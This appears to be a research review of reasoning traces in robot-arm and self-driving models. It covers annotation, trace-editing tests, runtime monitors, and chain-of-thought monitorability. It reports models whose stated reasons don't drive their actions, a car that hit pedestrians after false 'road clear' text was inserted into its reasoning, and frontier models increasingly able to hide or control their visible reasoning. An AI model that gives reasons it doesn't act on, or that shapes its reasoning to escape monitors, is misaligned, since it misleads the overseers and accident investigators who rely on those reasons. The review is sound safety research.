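Human review avoids some of a model's blind spots, but "human-verified" can mean many things. For *EmbodiedGPT*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues started with 9,645 first-person videos with written narrations. They removed videos with missing narrations (7.4% of the text), very short ones (0.9%) or an "unsure" tag (4.0%), and videos in which nobody handled an object, which left 3.85 million narrations. A model then generated plans, which the paper describes as filtered by meaning and then verified by people.

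The first filters catch text that is missing or expresses doubt, but they let confidently worded mistakes through. Human readers might catch these mistakes, but their chance of doing so depends heavily on whether they read every item or only a sample.

In *CoT-VLNBench*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues gave reviewers a narrower job. They recorded five hours of a four-legged robot moving through crowded places and had GPT-4.1 write the reasoning in four steps, covering the surroundings, nearby people and objects, the decision, and the path. People then reviewed and revised the text. GPT-4.1 had to choose each decision from four options for speed and four for direction, because free-form descriptions of a path were inconsistent and hard to score.

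A reviewer can quickly compare "turn left" with the recorded path and use the dataset's 3D boxes to help check claims about where people and obstacles are. However, the options don't include a reason for turning left. When a draft is fluent, reviewers may also accept a plausible reason that they would never have written themselves.

NVIDIA's procedure in *Alpamayo-R1* prevents explanations from including something nobody could have known at the time, like the knife in the third drawer. The annotator first sees only the two seconds before a decision and lists the things that could have caused it. The annotator then sees the next six seconds, chooses the decision from a fixed list and writes an explanation using the causes already listed. A second annotator checks each explanation, and experienced auditors re-examine 10–20% of them.

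Human-verified explanations are meant to make up only about a tenth of the data. GPT-5 writes the rest and is prompted to look for causes only in the first two seconds.

Even the human procedure can't establish what the driver was thinking. The rule about immediate causes makes annotators consistent, so two of them will probably both name the lorry, and both will be wrong if the driver was watching the light.

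The NVIDIA researchers argue that labels from a model don't have to be perfect to be useful, and their results support this. On difficult driving scenes, they measured how far the best of six predicted paths was from the one the car really took. Adding simple movement labels to the training data reduced the average distance by about 7%, and using causal explanations instead reduced it by 13%. The explanations helped despite their errors, but the comparison doesn't show how much more they would have helped if they had been error-free.

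Human review is most useful for estimating how many errors remain, but even a sample with no errors can leave many undetected in a large dataset. Suppose reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen traces and find no errors. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the reviewers can't rule out a rate of around 0.1%. At that rate, a dataset of 226 million samples, the size of the one used to train ERVLA, would contain about 226,000 errors.

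For rare events, the limit is much weaker. If failed grasps make up 1% of the data, the sample contains about 30 of them. Even if reviewers find no errors in those 30, nearly one in ten of the failed-grasp traces in the full dataset could be wrong. Developers who want reflections on failures should therefore sample failures separately. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see and choose traces at random. NVIDIA's auditors choose what to examine partly by each annotator's past performance, which is a good way to find errors but doesn't give the error rate for the whole dataset.

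The table sets out the best check for each kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Best check | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in the scene | Simulator state, or a person looking at the image | Anything the program ignores, such as coordinates or invented objects |
| The robot's movement | Calculation from measured positions | Sensor errors, and which object the robot was moving towards |
| Current sub-task | Changes in gripper state and motion | A wrong object name, which then covers the whole segment |
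| What has already happened | A log of outcomes, or a test built into the plan | Outcomes that no sensor recorded |
| Plan | A check of its form, then a trial run | Whether the demonstrator had this plan |
| Cause of a failure | A rerun with only that cause changed | Recordings that nobody can repeat |
| Reason for an action | Human review, with causes listed before the outcome is visible | A plausible reason that the demonstrator didn't have |

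## Whether people can rely on a robot's stated reasons

A robot trained on flawless annotations may still not act on the reasons it gives. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 explain about 50,000 moments of human driving, using the camera images, an accurate description of the scene and the path the driver then took. People reviewed about 5,000 of the explanations and sent back only two. Yet models trained to write such explanations before planning a path did about as well at planning as models trained on the paths alone. A short text with the car's speed, recent positions and navigation goal affected planning much more. One model that received only this text, with no images or reasoning, matched or beat the model that had all three.

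Song and colleagues call the reasoning an "ancillary byproduct" of training. Their comparison doesn't prove this, because a model might use its explanation and still plan no better than a model without one. But it does show that a model can learn to write reasons that its driving does not need. An accident investigator who trusts such reasons could blame a misread sign that had no effect on the steering. A safety monitor could allow a dangerous movement because the accompanying text is harmless.

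### How a student learns reasons it does not use

Supervised fine-tuning rewards the student for copying the trace z whether or not the action a depends on it. When the student predicts the action from the input x, the most it can gain on average by also reading the trace is

I(a; z | x) = H(a | x) − H(a | x, z),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the action. If the image and instruction already determine the action, this gain is zero and the student can ignore the trace.

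With hindsight annotation, much of the gain probably comes from words that nearly restate the action, such as "move left". A reason such as "because the plate is dirty" adds almost nothing once the trace has mentioned the sink. A student could therefore learn to follow the stated movement and recite the stated reason without acting on it, so the reason would not explain what the student did, even though the trace influenced it.

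### Finding and correcting mistakes

Readable traces can help people work out why a robot failed. Zawalski and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to pick up a screwdriver but reached for a hammer. Its trace had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver, which suggests a recognition error rather than a bad grasp. They warn that reading traces is not a "bullet-proof" method, because the policy could write one plan and carry out another, but they found that the traces often correlated strongly with the actions.

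Their experiment with human corrections, which raised success on the hardest tasks by 48 points, is better evidence that the text affects what the robot does. However, comments such as "the screwdriver is in the back right corner" also gave the robot information it had lacked or misread. The experiment shows that people can redirect a robot through its trace, but not that the original trace caused the original mistake. The shape of the hammer could have led separately to the wrong label and the wrong movement. The difference matters little to an operator who only wants the right tool, but an investigator needs to know whether the trace caused the mistake.

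### Changing the text

Researchers can test whether an action depends on a trace by changing the trace and keeping everything else the same. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with three driving models in a simulator. As a control, they removed each model's own text and put the same text back, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments. The table shows some of their results alongside two tests of the robot-arm policy DeepThinkVLA.

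| Model | What the researchers put in place of its trace | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ORION (car) | A text it had once written before braking | Planned path 0.44 m shorter over three seconds |
| ORION | The same text with the words shuffled | 0.43 m shorter |
| ORION | The word "depicts" over and over | 0.85 m shorter |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (car) | A reason to brake for another car, on an empty road | 0.39 m shorter over two seconds |
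| Alpamayo 1.5 | A reason to accelerate | 0.08 m longer |
| DeepThinkVLA (arm) | Its own trace with the wrong object names | Success down from 97.3% to 76.5% |
| DeepThinkVLA, harder benchmark | Nothing | Success 91% instead of 86%, possibly by chance |

ORION's text affects its path, but shuffling the words suggests that the text's meaning does not. Without that test, someone who replaced the text once and saw the path change would have concluded that the car was acting on its stated reasons.

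Alpamayo 1.5 does respond to the meaning of its stated reasons, which makes mistakes more dangerous because it can also act on false reasons. When Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly inserted text claiming that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. It always stopped when it wrote its own text. Even with the inserted text, it stopped for a car blocking the lane, probably because the obstacle was so prominent in the image. The model had trained on real roads, so the unfamiliar simulator images may have made it rely on text more than it normally would.

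The choice of tasks explains much of the apparent contradiction between the DeepThinkVLA results. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* reports the 21-point loss for tasks where only language determines the goal. On the three other task groups, wrong object names lowered success by 3 to 6 points, so the average loss over all four groups is about 8 points. *When Reasoning Helps Action* tested false object claims in 100 episodes of a related benchmark and found a change of between −5 and +7 points, which nearly overlaps with that average. In the related benchmark, though, correct reasoning led to 89% success and gibberish to 90%, so accurate text had no visible advantage.

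### Comparing words with movements

An observer without access to the model can still compare its text with its next movements. Agreement is weak evidence that the text caused the movement, because the same image can produce both. At low speed, ORION's statements about accelerating agreed with its movements 96.5% of the time. ORION had the best overall agreement of the three driving models, yet shuffling its words made no difference to its driving. Alpamayo 1.5 scored worse partly because it kept writing that the car should brake when the car was already moving very slowly.

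Disagreement between a robot's stated intention and its action can be more informative than agreement. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, about 81% of DeepThinkVLA's traces included an intention to grasp or release something. The gripper then moved as stated in 9.0% of those traces, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and did not move noticeably in 76.1%. Many of the motionless cases may be harmless, since a robot can state an intention to grasp an object while still approaching it. The contradictions are harder to dismiss, although some could come from the keyword search. If it counted "open the drawer" as an intention to open the gripper, it would record a contradiction when the gripper correctly closed on the handle.

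*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) tests a driving model that writes a scene description, a justification and a decision, then plans a path. Gemini judged five links, including whether the description fits the image and whether the path fits the justification. The model was trained on data from the United States, and the table gives its results on about 20,000 driving scenes in Germany.

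| Training | Path error | All five links consistent | Path fits the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| RL rewarding accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| RL rewarding traces that predict the answer | 5.55 | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| RL with a judge comparing the reasoning with an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| RL with a critic that scores the five links | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

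After supervised fine-tuning alone, the path matched the stated justification less than half the time. Reinforcement learning (RL) that rewarded accurate paths helped, which gives some support to annotating first and correcting later, but more than half of the traces still had at least one inconsistency. Rewarding traces for predicting the answer made them slightly less consistent than using no RL. Selecting training traces by how well they predict the action is a different procedure, but the result is a warning that predictive text need not be coherent.

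Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and graded the results, so the 61.4% figure may be too high. Foutter and colleagues point out that even a perfectly consistent trace could be a rationalisation, because the model might compute its path without using the text.

They then used an image generator to add dangers such as a falling cyclist to 66 scenes. The model trained with the critic responded to the danger in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. This is about five successes against three. The difference is too small to show that more consistent reasoning made the car safer. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to the cyclist and then steered without slowing down.

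A model can also misunderstand what matters in a scene and still drive well. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models which objects affected a car's behaviour and what would happen if something changed. Most questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would get about 46% right. The best model scored 70.6%, and four did worse than chance. The models' scores did not correlate significantly with how accurately they planned paths for the changed scenes. A study of only 13 models could easily miss a moderate correlation, but the results do show that an impressive explanation does not guarantee a suitable path.

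### Checks while the robot is running

Some systems check a robot's intended actions against its stated plan before it moves. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, built one for a simulated arm. The model controlling the arm writes plans such as "Now I need to pick up the soup" but sometimes makes the arm pick up the cream cheese instead. To catch this, the system has the model propose ten action sequences for its current plan, and a copy of the simulator predicts the result of each. GPT-4o checks the predicted final image against the plan, and the arm carries out the first sequence that passes.

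On familiar tasks, the system succeeded 94–97% of the time. With an unfamiliar background and camera angle, it succeeded only 45% of the time, though this was over 17 percentage points better than the next-best method. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of the room to predict outcomes. Wu and colleagues also note that GPT-4o can misjudge fine contact between gripper and object.

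This check makes the plan a better guide to what the robot will do, which is useful to someone standing nearby. It does not test the reasons for the plan. If the plan names the wrong object, the system will still choose the actions that best match the plan.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* describes a monitor for the reasoning itself. A separate model receives the camera image and the unfinished trace, and estimates whether the completed trace will be correct. For Alpamayo 1.5, it flagged 86.4% of the incorrect traces and 10.3% of the correct ones. Since 24.1% of the traces were incorrect, the share of false alarms among its warnings was

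0.759 × 0.103 / (0.759 × 0.103 + 0.241 × 0.864) ≈ 0.27.

Claude Opus 5 labeled the traces as correct or incorrect. When GPT-5.6 Sol labeled a smaller sample instead, the monitor detected only 71.2% of the incorrect traces.

The monitor can also steer the policy towards better wording, which takes 81% more computing time. Steering raised the share of correct driving traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 difficult clips, collisions fell from 46 to 32. The researchers chose these clips because the car originally strayed far from the recorded path, so some improvement might have appeared on any second run. But choosing the best of four complete traces didn't reduce collisions in the same clips, which suggests steering did help. Over all 888 clips, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, which could be due to chance.

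Making DeepThinkVLA's statements more accurate didn't improve its task performance. Steering raised the accuracy of its statements about whether it was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success went from 78.9% to 78.3%, as 68 failures became successes and 77 successes became failures. The improved traces would still have given an operator a better description of the scene.

### What carries over from language models

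Text agents seem to depend more consistently on their reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with most of the reasoning from another. In 68.9% of 396 mismatched pairs, the agent's preferred action matched the borrowed reasoning. These results probably overstate how much a robot's actions depend on its reasoning trace, because a robot, unlike a text agent, has a camera and can often see which object to pick up even when the trace is wrong.

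Emmons and colleagues (2025), discussed in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, argue that a model is easiest to monitor through its reasoning when it can't solve the task without writing out that reasoning. Such cases may be becoming rarer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

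Robot policies also start from pretrained models, so their reasoning text could likewise matter less as those models get stronger. But Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger base model than its predecessor, and its text had three to five times as much effect on its path. It had also gone through RL meant to align its reasoning with its actions, so training after pretraining can apparently make the text matter more.

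The institute also found that models have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The robot results show nothing similar. As Yu and colleagues point out, a false or contradictory statement is evidence of deception only if something else indicates deliberate concealment. A student that learned to imitate explanations can write a false one without hiding anything. A monitor for such a robot should therefore look for ordinary mistakes, which may be no less dangerous than deception.

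### Robots that write nothing

Policies trained with reasoning dropout can act without a trace, so a false sentence cannot redirect them, and an intruder in the robot's software cannot change its behaviour by editing the trace. However, nobody can read what the robot is about to do, and there are no stated reasons to examine after an accident.

ERVLA works this way by default, though *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* describes a switch that turns written reasoning back on. An investigator could turn it on and feed in the stored images to get an explanation. But the model would be writing that explanation only then, and in a different mode from the one it acted in, so the explanation could suggest what to test but would not be a record of the decision.

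| What the investigator wants to know | Robot with a stored trace | Robot without one |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot did | Commands and measured positions | The same |
| What it recognised | Object names, possibly wrong or unused | Only what tests on the stored images reveal |
| What it was going to do next | A stated plan it may not have followed | A guess from its movements |
| Why it acted | One possible reason to test | Reasons the investigator has to think of |

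In both cases, the best evidence would come from rerunning the decision with one thing changed. Chembu and colleagues define a cause this way, counting an object as active if the car would have behaved differently without it. If a car stopped behind a lorry at a red light, an investigator could edit the stored images to make the light green. If the model still planned to stop, the red light was not necessary for the decision. The investigator could then remove the lorry. Edited images may cause errors in a model that wasn't trained on them, so edits of a similar size that shouldn't affect the decision would be a useful control.

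To rerun the model after an accident, the developer has to keep the exact model version, the images as the model received them, the instruction, the position readings and any random numbers used to generate the movement. If the robot wrote a trace, the developer also has to log when each sentence was written. Zawalski and colleagues reused parts of a trace for several steps to save time, so the last sentence before a collision may describe a scene that had already changed.
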